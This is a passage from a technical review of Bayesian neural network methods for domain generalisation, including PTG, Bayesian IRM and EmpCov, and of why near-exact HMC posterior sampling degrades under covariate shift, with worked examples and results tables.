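An average of several Gaussians is usually not a Gaussian. PTG replaces it with the single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. If $q_i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ for some weight, then

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i^2 - \mu^2.$$

The first term of the variance is the average uncertainty within a domain. The other two together measure how far apart the domains' means are.

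In each training cycle, every domain's network takes a step on a batch of its own images, with a learning rate between a twentieth and a half of the original one. PTG then averages these networks and updates the result, along with one classifier that all domains share, on the merged batch. In the printed algorithm, the next cycle recomputes the average from the domain networks, so only the classifier keeps its updates from the merged batches. Training takes 50 iterations, or 1.4 passes through the data. All the domain networks have to be loaded at once, so Shen and colleagues recommended at least 24 GB of memory.

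### Averaging compared with pooling

In an example with one weight and two source domains, the first domain's posterior has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 3 and variance 1. PTG's formula gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + (1 + 9)/2 − 4 = 2.

Bayes' rule combines two independent datasets differently. It multiplies the evidence:

$$p(w|D_1, \dots, D_N) \propto \frac{\prod_i p(w|D_i)}{p(w)^{N-1}}.$$

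With a flat prior, the denominator is constant, so the posterior is proportional to the product of the two Gaussians. Their precisions (one over the variance) add up to 2, so the variance is 0.5, and the mean is still 2. Pooling therefore gives a smaller variance than either domain alone, while averaging gives a larger one, four times the pooled variance.

The gap grows with the number of domains. If a hundred domains each gave a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, pooling would shrink the variance to 0.01, while averaging would leave it at 1. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) is also based on the pooling rule. It is a variational version of IRM for domains that arrive one after another, and it uses the distribution learned from earlier domains as the prior for the next. With exact inference, this gives a variance of 0.5 in the earlier example.

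The theorem is correct as a statement about probabilities, but PTG misapplies it when averaging posteriors across domains. The theorem holds the invariant information $D^c$ fixed, whereas the photo and cartoon domains contain different images, so each supplies a different sample of whatever is invariant. Averaging their posteriors therefore averages over the invariant information as well as the domain-specific information. Three domains also provide three sets of invariant evidence, which should narrow the posterior, but the average treats them as if there were only one.

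The averaging looks more reasonable under a different model. Suppose each domain has its own best value for the weight, drawn from a common Gaussian, and the aim is to guess the value for a new domain. The sample variance of the two means, 1 and 3, is 2. Estimation error accounts for 1 of that, which leaves 1 for real differences between domains. The centre of the common Gaussian is itself uncertain, with variance 1. A new domain's weight then has mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, the same as PTG's answer. The exact match is a coincidence, because if both domains had mean 2, this model would give a variance of 0.5 and PTG would give 1. Still, widening a weight's distribution where domains disagree is sensible when the next domain may disagree too, and I think this is a better defence of PTG than its theorem.

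Returning to a single Gaussian can also make PTG assign its highest density to a weight that has low density under each domain's posterior. If the two means were 0 and 4, for example, the combined distribution would peak at 2, where each domain's posterior has only 14% of its maximum density. The shared starting point and low learning rate presumably prevent most such cases.

### How much of PTG needs a distribution

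PTG averaged 66.5%, against 64.0% for ERM and 63.9% for the plain Bayesian network it starts from, and it beat ERM on all four datasets. This appears to be the best result for weight uncertainty under a common protocol.

Shen and colleagues also built a version without distributions, PTG-Lite. It starts from an ERM network, trains one deterministic copy per domain and averages the copies' weights. It then removes any weight whose coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across domains divided by the mean) exceeds a cut-off of 0.05 or 0.1. Finally, it updates the resulting network by ERM.

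PTG-Lite averaged 66.2%, keeping 2.15 points of PTG's 2.5-point gain over ERM without using a weight distribution. The remaining third of a point is about twice its standard error over seeds. PTG-Lite beat PTG on Terra Incognita and with ResNet-50 (71.5% to 71.0%), and matched it when the settings were chosen on a held-out source domain (69.0% each). Shen and colleagues attributed the ResNet-50 result to a memory-saving shortcut that weakened PTG. Even so, most of the improvement comes from something other than uncertainty.

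It is unclear what that something is. PTG-Lite's rule for removing weights depends partly on their size. A weight with the values 1.00, 1.05 and 0.95 in the three domain networks has a coefficient of variation of 0.04, so PTG-Lite keeps it. A weight with the values 0.010, 0.015 and 0.005 has a coefficient of variation of 0.41, so PTG-Lite removes it, although it varies only a tenth as much in absolute terms. PTG-Lite must therefore prune many small weights, and these may have little to do with any particular domain.

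Averaging the copies could also explain PTG-Lite's results. Shen and colleagues said that they used no weight averaging or ensembles, to show the influence of PTG directly, and they left ensemble methods out of the comparison. But PTG-Lite itself averages the weights of several networks. Two controls would have helped: ERM training continued for 50 iterations at the reduced learning rate, and an average of copies trained on random thirds of the pooled data instead of on separate domains. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the domain structure matters.

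PTG can also start from a network trained with an invariance penalty, which is another test of combining the two remedies. Starting from CORAL instead of ERM changed PTG's accuracy by +0.8 points on PACS, −0.1 on VLCS, +1.7 on Office-Home and −2.7 on Terra Incognita, while the average stayed at 66.5%. CORAL shows the same pattern without PTG, so the penalty's effects on each dataset persisted under PTG and again cancelled out in the average. The best starting point was Fish, which encourages the gradients of different domains to agree and averaged 67.1% with PTG.

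The PTG paper by Shen and colleagues seems to have remained a preprint, which is how the dblp bibliography still listed it in September 2024. No other group appears to have rerun the experiments, so all the figures for PTG come from the group that invented it.

### A posterior inside the IRM penalty

IRM did worse than ERM on every dataset in the comparison, and by more than nine points on both Office-Home and Terra Incognita. Bayesian IRM beat IRM by 4.9 points on average and finished half a point below ERM. Its improvement over IRM is the largest effect of any Bayesian treatment in the comparison, but it comes from undoing most of the harm done by the IRM penalty.

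Overfitting motivated Bayesian IRM. Lin and co-authors pointed out that a network with zero loss on every training example satisfies IRM's constraint, because no other classifier could do better in any domain. For IRMv1, this is the extreme case of the bound that Yoshida and Slavakis later proved. Such a network also has zero V-REx penalty.

In one experiment, a network was trained on Colored MNIST with plain ERM, and the invariance penalty was measured but not applied. The penalty rose at first, then fell to zero as the network memorised the training set, while the share of test images whose predicted label changed with their colour stayed between 60% and 70%. The penalty reached zero faster with larger networks and with fewer images.

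Bayesian IRM replaces the single classifier in the penalty with distributions. Let $g$ be the feature extractor. Let $q$ be an approximate posterior for the classifier given the data of all source domains, and $q_e$ the corresponding posterior given the data of domain $e$ alone. Up to scaling, the network minimises

$$\sum_e \Big( \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}[R_e(h \circ g)] + \lambda \big( \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}[R_e(h \circ g)] - \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q_e}[R_e(h \circ g)] \big) \Big).$$

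The term after $\lambda$ is the penalty, which measures how much domain $e$ would gain from having its own posterior over classifiers instead of the shared one. If the features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, all these posteriors agree once there is enough data, and the penalty goes to zero.

Fitting a posterior for every domain at every training step would be slow, so the method gets the mean of $q_e$ by moving the mean of $q$ one gradient step towards a lower loss on domain $e$. It uses the same random noise for both distributions, so that most of the sampling error cancels in the subtraction. In their supplement, Lin and co-authors simplify the method further by reducing the classifier to a single number that multiplies the network's output, as in IRMv1. Its mean stays at 1, and they set its variance by hand as a hyperparameter.

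That makes "posterior" a generous word, because the width no longer depends on the data. It also shows what the method does. To first order, the penalty equals

$$\left( \frac{d}{dm}\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[R_e((m + \tau\epsilon) \cdot f)\big]\Big|_{m=1} \right)^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\tau$ is the chosen standard deviation. At $\tau = 0$ this is the IRMv1 penalty. Bayesian IRM is therefore close to IRMv1 with random noise on the scale of the output.

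Noise in the scale stops the network from making the loss and the penalty vanish by memorising images with great confidence. Suppose the network gives a memorised image log-odds of 10 in favour of the training label. With the scale fixed at 1, the loss is 0.00005 and its derivative is −0.0005, so the image adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the scale has a standard deviation of 1, it is negative in about 16% of draws, and each of those turns a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. The average loss is then 0.87, higher than the 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction, and the average derivative is about −1.6.

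### Original tests of Bayesian IRM

The main test in Lin and co-authors' paper was Colored MNIST with fewer and fewer training images. Accuracy on the test domain, where colour misleads, was as follows, in per cent:

| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.80 | 13.58 | 18.20 | 21.04 |
| IRMv1 | 67.45 | 58.67 | 35.60 | 26.19 |
| V-REx | 69.12 | 63.35 | 43.17 | 32.55 |
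| Method of Xiao and colleagues | 50.22 | 44.21 | 43.14 | 43.83 |
| Bayesian IRM | 69.97 | 67.02 | 66.40 | 60.01 |
| ERM on images without the colour cue | 72.45 | 69.45 | 66.99 | 64.15 |

The Bayesian version is ahead of V-REx by 0.85 points with all the data and by 27 points with a tenth of it. Network size made a similar difference. With 10,000 images, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units lowered V-REx from 55.2% to 32.4%, but Bayesian IRM only from 67.4% to 63.5%. Both results fit the overfitting argument well.

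Ordinary regularisation did not close the gap with Bayesian IRM. With 10,000 images, ten times more weight decay raised IRMv1 from 35.6% to 49.8%. Adding early stopping brought it to 50.7%, still almost 16 points below Bayesian IRM. An ablation with 20,000 images compared the full method (67.0%) with a version that used point estimates (57.3%) and a version without shared noise (63.9%). Using distributions instead of point estimates therefore added almost ten points, though part of that gain depends on the shared noise. The tests did not include dropout or other forms of noise, which are the closest alternatives to a hand-set random scale.

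The row for Xiao and colleagues gives the most direct comparison between two ways of combining uncertainty and invariance. Their method does much worse than Bayesian IRM, which Lin and co-authors attributed to label noise. Colored MNIST flips 25% of its labels, so in 37.5% of same-label pairs the two images come from different digit groups (low or high). A penalty that pulls same-label images together therefore also pulls low digits towards high ones. PACS has no deliberate label noise, so this result does not carry over to the ablation, but it does show that the probabilistic penalty relies on clean labels.

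Lin and co-authors also built harder versions of the same problem. ColoredObject pastes everyday objects on coloured backgrounds, and CifarMnist joins a small photograph to a handwritten digit that usually, but not reliably, goes with the label. Bayesian IRM scored 78.1% on ColoredObject and 59.3% on CifarMnist, compared with 73.5% and 52.3% for the best deterministic IRM method and 49.8% and 39.5% for ERM.

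The method uses one fixed classifier at test time, so the gain must come from better features learned in training, not from averaging predictions. These results also all come from datasets with a misleading cue that reverses between training and test, which is the kind of shift IRM was designed for. Bayesian IRM lost its advantage over ERM on the photographs and drawings in Shen and colleagues' comparison.

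### Calibration of Bayesian IRM

Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, tested ERM and five versions of IRM, including the Bayesian one. They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and computed its variance across domains because they reasoned that an invariant network should be equally overconfident in every domain. Calibration can be consistent across domains but poor, although in their experiments a lower variance usually coincided with a lower calibration error.

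On Colored MNIST, Bayesian IRM had similar errors in training and test domains, as did IRMv1, while ERM was much worse calibrated in the test domain. The results on the other datasets were less favourable:

| Dataset and target | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, 0° | 2.21 | 3.61 | 1.85 |
| PACS, art paintings | 19.86 | 23.62 | 45.78 |
| VLCS, Pascal VOC | 17.97 | 65.99 | 12.84 |
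| Average | 13.35 | 31.07 | 20.16 |

These are variances of the calibration error, so lower is better. On average, Bayesian IRM was more consistent than IRMv1 and less consistent than ERM. Its variance on PACS was the highest of the six methods, but the spread over three seeds was ±14 for Bayesian IRM and ±17 for ERM, so even that gap is uncertain. IB-IRM, which compresses the features and does not use a distribution over weights, was probably the most consistent, with an average variance of 9.36. A game-based version of IRM had a slightly lower average of 9.22 but a far larger spread.

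Bayesian IRM also had the lowest accuracy of the six methods on PACS, 67.2% against 73.8% for ERM. This result deserves less weight than Shen and colleagues' 81.1% against 79.8%, because Yoshida and Naganuma used one target style and stopped training where the methods' test accuracies were closest. That stopping rule is reasonable for comparing calibration, but it uses target labels and was not meant to rank methods by accuracy.

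### The causal-invariant Bayesian network

*Robust Domain Generalisation with Causal Invariant Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2024), a workshop paper, uses a more elaborate design. It starts from causal theory, in which a network should predict what would happen if someone intervened to set the image, rather than what merely correlates with the image. The formula for this prediction averages over weights and over other images. In practice, a ResNet-18 encodes the input and 16 randomly chosen context images. The network adds each context image's features to the input's features, and a small classifier with Bayesian first and last layers labels the sums. The final prediction is the average over contexts and over 16 weight samples. Training also mixes the context images' labels into the true label.

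On CIFAR-10, the method reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for a plain ResNet-18. On test images shifted sideways or up and down, it gained 4.7 points for the smallest shifts (59.9% to 64.6%) and 1.7 points for the largest (28.4% to 30.1%). It also beat the plain network on most pairs of Office-Home domains, with little or no gain when trained on the art domain.

The experiment provides little evidence in favour of weight uncertainty, however. Gendron and colleagues found that the number of weight samples had a negligible effect on accuracy, while using four context images instead of one helped a lot. They did not test the same design with an ordinary classifier. The baseline was also undertrained, since a ResNet-18 can score well above 90% on CIFAR-10. At test time, they computed normalisation statistics from batches of shifted images, which gave the network some information about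 the target domain.

### Successors since 2024

More recent work, including some by members of Shen and colleagues' group, has mostly kept the Bayesian vocabulary but moved the uncertainty away from the weights. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalization Guided by Large-Scale Pre-Trained Priors*, used a large pretrained model as a prior throughout fine-tuning instead of only as a starting point, because such a model already resists domain shift to some extent. The useful part of Bayes' rule here is the prior, which a method can exploit with a single weight setting. Chu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization via domain uncertainty shrinkage*, estimated each domain's uncertainty with evidential deep learning, in which one deterministic network outputs a distribution over the label probabilities, and tested their method on DomainBed.

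*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts a posterior over which set of features is invariant, whereas earlier methods used hypothesis tests or penalties to pick one set. The cause-and-effect regression used to motivate IRM has two inputs, so the posterior would give a probability to each of four possible sets. *CGU-BAYES* (2026) applies similar reasoning to image classifiers. Limited data may not identify the right causal graph, a diagram of what causes what in the data, so the method averages predictions over many possible graphs. It has to approximate the posterior over graphs for a target image, because the exact posterior depends on the image's label and on unobserved causes.

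These approaches address a weakness that PTG and Bayesian IRM share. A distribution over weights represents uncertainty about which network fits the source data, whereas the main uncertainty in domain generalisation is which regularities will hold in the next domain. A posterior over feature sets or causal graphs represents that uncertainty directly. This does not necessarily make its classifiers more accurate than well-tuned ERM, and neither kind of method has yet been compared with the plain Bayesian neural network under Shen and colleagues' protocol.

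## Near-exact posterior sampling and its failure under covariate shift

Most of the Bayesian networks compared so far used a rough approximation of the weight posterior, usually a mean-field Gaussian. Their mediocre results on shifted data could therefore come from the approximation rather than from Bayesian averaging itself. Two papers from 2021 tested this by sampling from the posterior almost exactly, which took an enormous amount of computation. The resulting networks beat ordinary networks on images like those they were trained on, but often did much worse on shifted images.

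### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples weight settings from the posterior by simulating a particle whose position is the current weight setting. The particle slides over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior density, so high-density settings lie in valleys. Each iteration gives the particle a random push and follows its path in many tiny steps, each of which needs the gradient of the loss over the whole training set. The end point is a proposal for the next sample, and an accept-or-reject rule corrects for the error of moving in steps by sometimes keeping the old setting. Over a long enough run, the samples follow the true posterior. Unlike mean-field variational inference, HMC assumes nothing about the posterior's shape.

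In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a 20-layer ResNet with 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images and a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each of three independent chains produced 240 samples after 50 warm-up samples. In total, the chains needed more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. One sample took about an hour on 512 TPU chips.

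No test can prove that a sampler has found the whole posterior, but the chains can be compared with one another. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on clean test images, the pooled chains varied hardly more than a single chain, although some individual weights differed a lot between chains. The top predictions of one chain matched those of the other two on 94% of clean images but only 86% of corrupted ones, so "near-exact" describes the results on shifted data less well.

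### CIFAR-10 with and without corruption

The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C. Accuracies in the table are percentages averaged over 16 corruptions at five intensities. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a sampler that needs less computation because it works with small batches and skips the accept-or-reject rule.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
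| HMC | 89.64 | 70.91 | 18.7 |
| One ordinary network (MAP) | 83.44 | 71.04 | 12.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 76.99 | 11.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45 | 75.40 | 11.1 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 78.80 | 10.5 |

HMC had the highest accuracy on clean images but lost the most accuracy on corrupted ones, where it was on average as accurate as the single network. It fell behind the single network mainly at high corruption intensities, and its result on heavily pixelated images (44% against 69%) is an extreme case. The ensemble and SGLD are the more practical comparison, and they were six and eight points more accurate than HMC, respectively, on corrupted images.

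Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggested that an approximate Bayesian method may do well on corrupted images because it approximates the posterior poorly. As evidence, they cited samplers that matched HMC's predictions more closely but were less robust. A version of the small-batch sampler with momentum and a cyclical learning rate agreed with HMC on 80.9% of corrupted images, compared with 78.0% for SGLD, but was less accurate (76.4% compared with 78.8%). This is weak evidence by itself, because agreeing more often with a method that makes many mistakes tends to lower accuracy.

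The sampled posterior had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and on IMDB film reviews. It was also slightly better than deep ensembles at detecting images from other datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.857 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 on house numbers, while the ensembles scored 0.853 on both. Specialised detectors beat both methods, most clearly on house numbers.

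### Other shifts, on smaller networks

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure using networks small enough to sample many times. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, and a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Each HMC run used one chain with 90 retained samples, and the baselines were a MAP network and a deep ensemble of ten networks.

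The results on shifted data varied with the network and the kind of shift:

- **MNIST to SVHN.** With the convolutional network, the Bayesian average was nearly 20 points less accurate than both baselines. With the fully connected network, all the methods performed similarly.
- **CIFAR-10 to STL-10.** The Bayesian average beat the MAP network but was well behind the ensemble.
- **Corrupted MNIST.** Bayesian averaging was competitive when the corruption sheared, scaled, rotated or shifted the digit. Under fog and increased brightness, the convolutional network with a Laplace prior fell to the level of random guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90%.
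- **Corrupted CIFAR-10.** The Bayesian average did worse than the MAP network on every type of added noise.

Calibration followed a similar pattern on the small CIFAR-10 network. The Bayesian average had better mean log-likelihood and calibration error than the MAP network, but was much worse than the ensemble under heavy corruption. On the strongest impulse noise and pixelation, it was worse than the MAP network on both measures. Averaging therefore did not reliably lower the network's confidence on images it misclassified.

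The failure is not due to drawing too few posterior samples. On brightened digits, the fully connected network scored 23.7% with ten samples and 23.4% with 1,200. On striped digits, accuracy rose from 28% with ten samples to 35% with 100 and 38% with 1,200.

### A weight that the training data never uses

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so some pixels near the edge are zero in every training image. Let $w$ be a first-layer weight attached to one of these dead pixels.

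1. For every training image, the network multiplies $w$ by zero, so changing $w$ changes no prediction.
2. The likelihood is therefore the same for every value of $w$.
3. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. If the prior makes $w$ independent of the other weights, the posterior of $w$ is exactly its prior, however many images the training set contains.
4. The MAP estimate takes the value of $w$ with the highest density, which is zero for a Gaussian prior. In ordinary training, weight decay shrinks $w$ towards zero and nothing in the data opposes it.
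5. If noise lights up the pixel at test time, the MAP network ignores it, while each sampled network multiplies it by a random number.

Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1, the pixel has value 1 in a test image, and the rest of the image adds nothing to the neuron's input. The neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its output is $\max(0, w)$. Half of the sampled weights are negative and give zero. The other half give 0.80 on average. The expected output is

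$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,w)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40,$$

against 0 for the MAP network. If 100 dead pixels light up together, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of 10 and the expected output is 4.0. A strip of noise along the edge can therefore swamp the signal from the digit.

This argument depends on the ReLU, because without it the positive and negative draws would cancel and the expected output would be zero. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved that in Bayesian linear regression the average prediction equals the MAP prediction, even for inputs unlike the training data. The neuron in the first section had no ReLU, which is why its uncertain weights lowered its confidence without changing its labels. In a deep network the random outputs pass through further layers, and the errors no longer cancel. If the pixel is bright enough, a sampled network's label can depend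 only on the random weights and not on the digit. The proof of this assumes that the other weights are bounded and that one class score is clearly higher than the others.

The MAP network's advantage comes partly from its small initial weights. Weight decay pulls unused weights towards zero, but networks also usually start with small weights. In the experiments, small initial weights kept ordinary training robust even without weight decay, while larger ones reduced accuracy on most corruptions.

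### Linear dependencies

Dead pixels are rare outside MNIST, and deleting them would be easy. The general result covers any direction in input space along which the training data do not vary. Suppose that every training input satisfies

$$c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + \dots + c_m x_m = c_0$$

for some fixed numbers $c_0, \dots, c_m$, and that the first layer's weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance. For each first-layer neuron, the matching combination of weights and bias, $c_1 w_1 + \dots + c_m w_m - c_0 b$, then keeps its prior distribution. The MAP estimate sets it to zero. A test input that breaks the equation affects the Bayesian average but not the MAP prediction. The proof rotates the coordinates so that the constant direction becomes a single dead input. This works because independent Gaussians with equal variance look the same after any rotation.

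For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, and fitting the data requires their weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, to sum to about 1. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ never affects a training prediction. MAP sets both weights to 0.5, whereas posterior samples include pairs like 1.2 and −0.2. Both methods give an output near 1 when the pixels are (1, 1). For a test image with pixels (1, 0), MAP gives 0.5, while the sampled outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.7.

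Real images rarely satisfy such an equation exactly, but nearly satisfying it has almost the same effect. In a linear model with noise and prior variances of 1, the posterior variance along a direction is $1/(1 + n s^2)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $s$ is the typical size of the input along that direction. With 50,000 examples and $s = 0.001$, the variance is still 0.95, so the posterior along that direction is almost the same as the prior. At $s = 0.1$ the variance is 0.002. Small training sets cause the same problem. With 50 MNIST images, HMC scored 53.4% and MAP 66.4%, but they were level at 1,000 images.

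The result takes a slightly different form for convolutional layers, because a filter applies the same weights across the whole image. A dead corner pixel is harmless, since the weight that multiplies it also multiplies nonzero pixels elsewhere. The relevant inputs are the patches that the filter covers, which are 5 by 5 pixels in these networks. If all patches from all training images satisfy the same linear equation, the corresponding combination of filter weights keeps its prior distribution.

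Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked the theory in two ways. They projected first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training data, directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Along low-variance components, the HMC samples were distributed almost exactly like the prior, and the MAP weights were near zero. They then added noise to test digits along either the 50 lowest-variance or the 50 highest-variance components. MAP was very robust to low-variance noise and the Bayesian average was not, but both were about equally robust to high-variance noise. This is the most convincing evidence for the mechanism, because the theory predicts which noise should matter. The theory also explains why the convolutional network coped with shifted digits, because moving a digit hardly changes its 5 by 5 patches.

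### Why ensembles and cruder approximations escape

Every member of a deep ensemble is a MAP solution with its unused weights near zero, so the ensemble average also ignores the new inputs. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout, two other popular approximations, stay close to a MAP solution too. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in ordinary training, when weight decay has shrunk the unused weight combinations. Monte Carlo dropout averages predictions while randomly switching off units of one trained network, and if the full network ignores an input, its parts should mostly ignore it as well.

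Variational inference is more complicated. A Gaussian approximation that allowed weights to vary together would reproduce the prior along every unused direction, and would fail as HMC does. The mean-field version treats weights as independent, so it cannot represent a posterior in which $w_1 + w_2$ is certain and $w_1 - w_2$ is not. The two-pixel example shows what it does instead. Suppose 100 training examples have both pixels equal to 1, and both the noise and prior variances are 1. The standard deviations of the neuron's output before the ReLU are:

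| Test pixels | Exact posterior | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in training | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| (1, 0), never seen in training | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The mean-field approximation is too uncertain about the familiar input and far too certain about the new one. This overconfidence on the new input makes it robust, because it omits the uncertainty that would harm its predictions. Dead pixels are an exception because each involves one weight at a time, so the mean-field approximation gives that weight its prior.

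The experiments agree with this account. The fully connected network had the following accuracies on MNIST, in per cent:

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Change of scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripes | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

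Under Gaussian noise, mean-field inference recovers most, but not all, of the accuracy that HMC loses, as one would expect from the dead pixels. It also beats MAP by 18 points on brightness and 14 on stripes, which the theory of unused weights does not explain.

HMC does better than MAP under some shifts. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also trained on digits with ten extra pixels that revealed the label, then tested without them. With the fully connected network, HMC scored 90.8% and MAP 88.7%. With the convolutional network, HMC scored 64.3%, MAP 48.6% and a deep ensemble 73.0%. Here the misleading pixels are active in the training data, and averaging over weights seems to reduce the reliance on them. This is closer to the problem that invariance penalties address, although the experiment had only one source domain.

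### Repairing the prior

If unused weights keep their prior, a better prior should help. Heavier-tailed priors did not. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried Laplace, Student-t and similar families at several scales, and none matched MAP across the corruptions. They then designed a prior, EmpCov, that depends on the training inputs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the weights of each first-layer neuron have the prior

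$$w \sim N(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the training data vary a lot, the prior is wide. Along a constant direction its variance is only $\epsilon$. In the dead-pixel example, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ would lower the expected output from 0.40 to 0.004. For convolutions, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the patches. The prior uses no labels.

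EmpCov improved the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 on nearly every shift, and brought both to about the level of deep ensembles. The gains were largest for added noise and for the changes of dataset (SVHN and STL-10). For the convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. Three problems remain:

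- It barely helped that network with brightness or fog and slightly hurt it on stripes. Adding a constant to every pixel shifts a filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights, which EmpCov does not control. A large negative shift makes the ReLU output zero everywhere. A second prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights small fixed most of the damage from brightness and fog, but did not help with Gaussian noise.
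- On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than MAP.
- On the digits with label-revealing pixels, it lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. Those pixels vary a lot in training, so the prior gives their weights more room.

EmpCov also applies only to the first layer. Wang and Aitchison (2022) introduced ShiftMatch in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*. At every layer, it transforms a batch of test features so that their means and spatial covariances match those of the training features. It leaves training images unchanged, so Wang and Aitchison could reuse the ResNet's existing HMC samples rather than repeat the compute-intensive sampling. At the highest corruption level on CIFAR-10-C, ShiftMatch improved accuracy by 24.6% for HMC and 12.4% for ensembles, after which the two performed about equally.

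That result supports the diagnosis, because HMC's disadvantage disappears once the features vary only as they did in training. An ensemble with the same correction did just as well, so the result does not show that Bayesian averaging beats ensembles on corrupted images. ShiftMatch also needs a batch of unlabelled images with the same corruption, which domain generalisation does not allow.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, also changed the prior. Theirs depends on both the training inputs and the new inputs, and raises uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. They reported substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift. EmpCov makes the network ignore unfamiliar directions so that it can still classify the image, whereas this prior lowers the network's confidence. The choice between them depends on whether accuracy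 or reliable uncertainty estimates matter more.

### Cold posteriors

Another proposed repair is a cold posterior, which raises the posterior density to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below 1. This concentrates the samples around the weights with the highest posterior density, and at very low temperatures the averaged prediction is close to a MAP prediction. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks needed $T < 1$ to match ordinary training even on unshifted data, which would be odd if the prior and likelihood were right.

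Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues traced most of this effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of images. Using Wenzel and colleagues' code with their ResNet-20, they found that lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation, but reduced it from 84.3% to 80.8% without augmentation. Augmented copies add information that the likelihood does not count properly, so a sharper posterior may be a reasonable correction.

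On shifted data, cooling helps only with some corruptions. At $T = 0.001$, HMC was as robust to Gaussian noise on MNIST as ordinary training. But at $T = 0.01$, cooling hurt accuracy on brightened and striped digits and made little difference on average across all corruptions. A cold posterior narrows the distribution of unused weights, so it should help with noise. But it also narrows the rest of the posterior, which loses much of the averaging that made HMC better on clean images.

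The newest study of the cold posterior effect, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026), suggests that the inference method contributes to it. The study combined several approximate methods with four prior families and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. Mean-field inference benefited clearly from cooling even without data augmentation, so augmentation is not the only cause. Whether the prior was Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy or Student-t hardly mattered. The study cites recent evidence that mean-field inference overestimates the variance of predictions, which cooling would correct. The two-pixel example shows the same error on familiar inputs (0.14 against 0.10). The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and were not about domain shift, so they do not show which temperature is best on a new domain.

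### Samplers since 2025

Full-batch HMC remains the reference method but is still too slow for ordinary use. Newer samplers use small batches, and many start from trained networks. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) adapted to small batches a sampler that had explored neural network posteriors faster than HMC. They proved that uneven noise from small batches biases the sampler, reduced the bias by rescaling the gradients, and started ten chains, each from a different MAP solution. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) presents a small-batch sampler and checks it against exact HMC. Networks sampled at intermediate temperatures generalised best, about as well as networks trained in the ordinary way.

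A sampling chain started from a MAP solution begins with its unused weights near zero and only gradually spreads them out to match the prior. Under covariate shift, a short chain might therefore be more robust than a long one because it has not converged. This is a prediction from the theory of unused weights, not a result from these papers. It would be easy to test by measuring accuracy on corrupted images as the chain runs.

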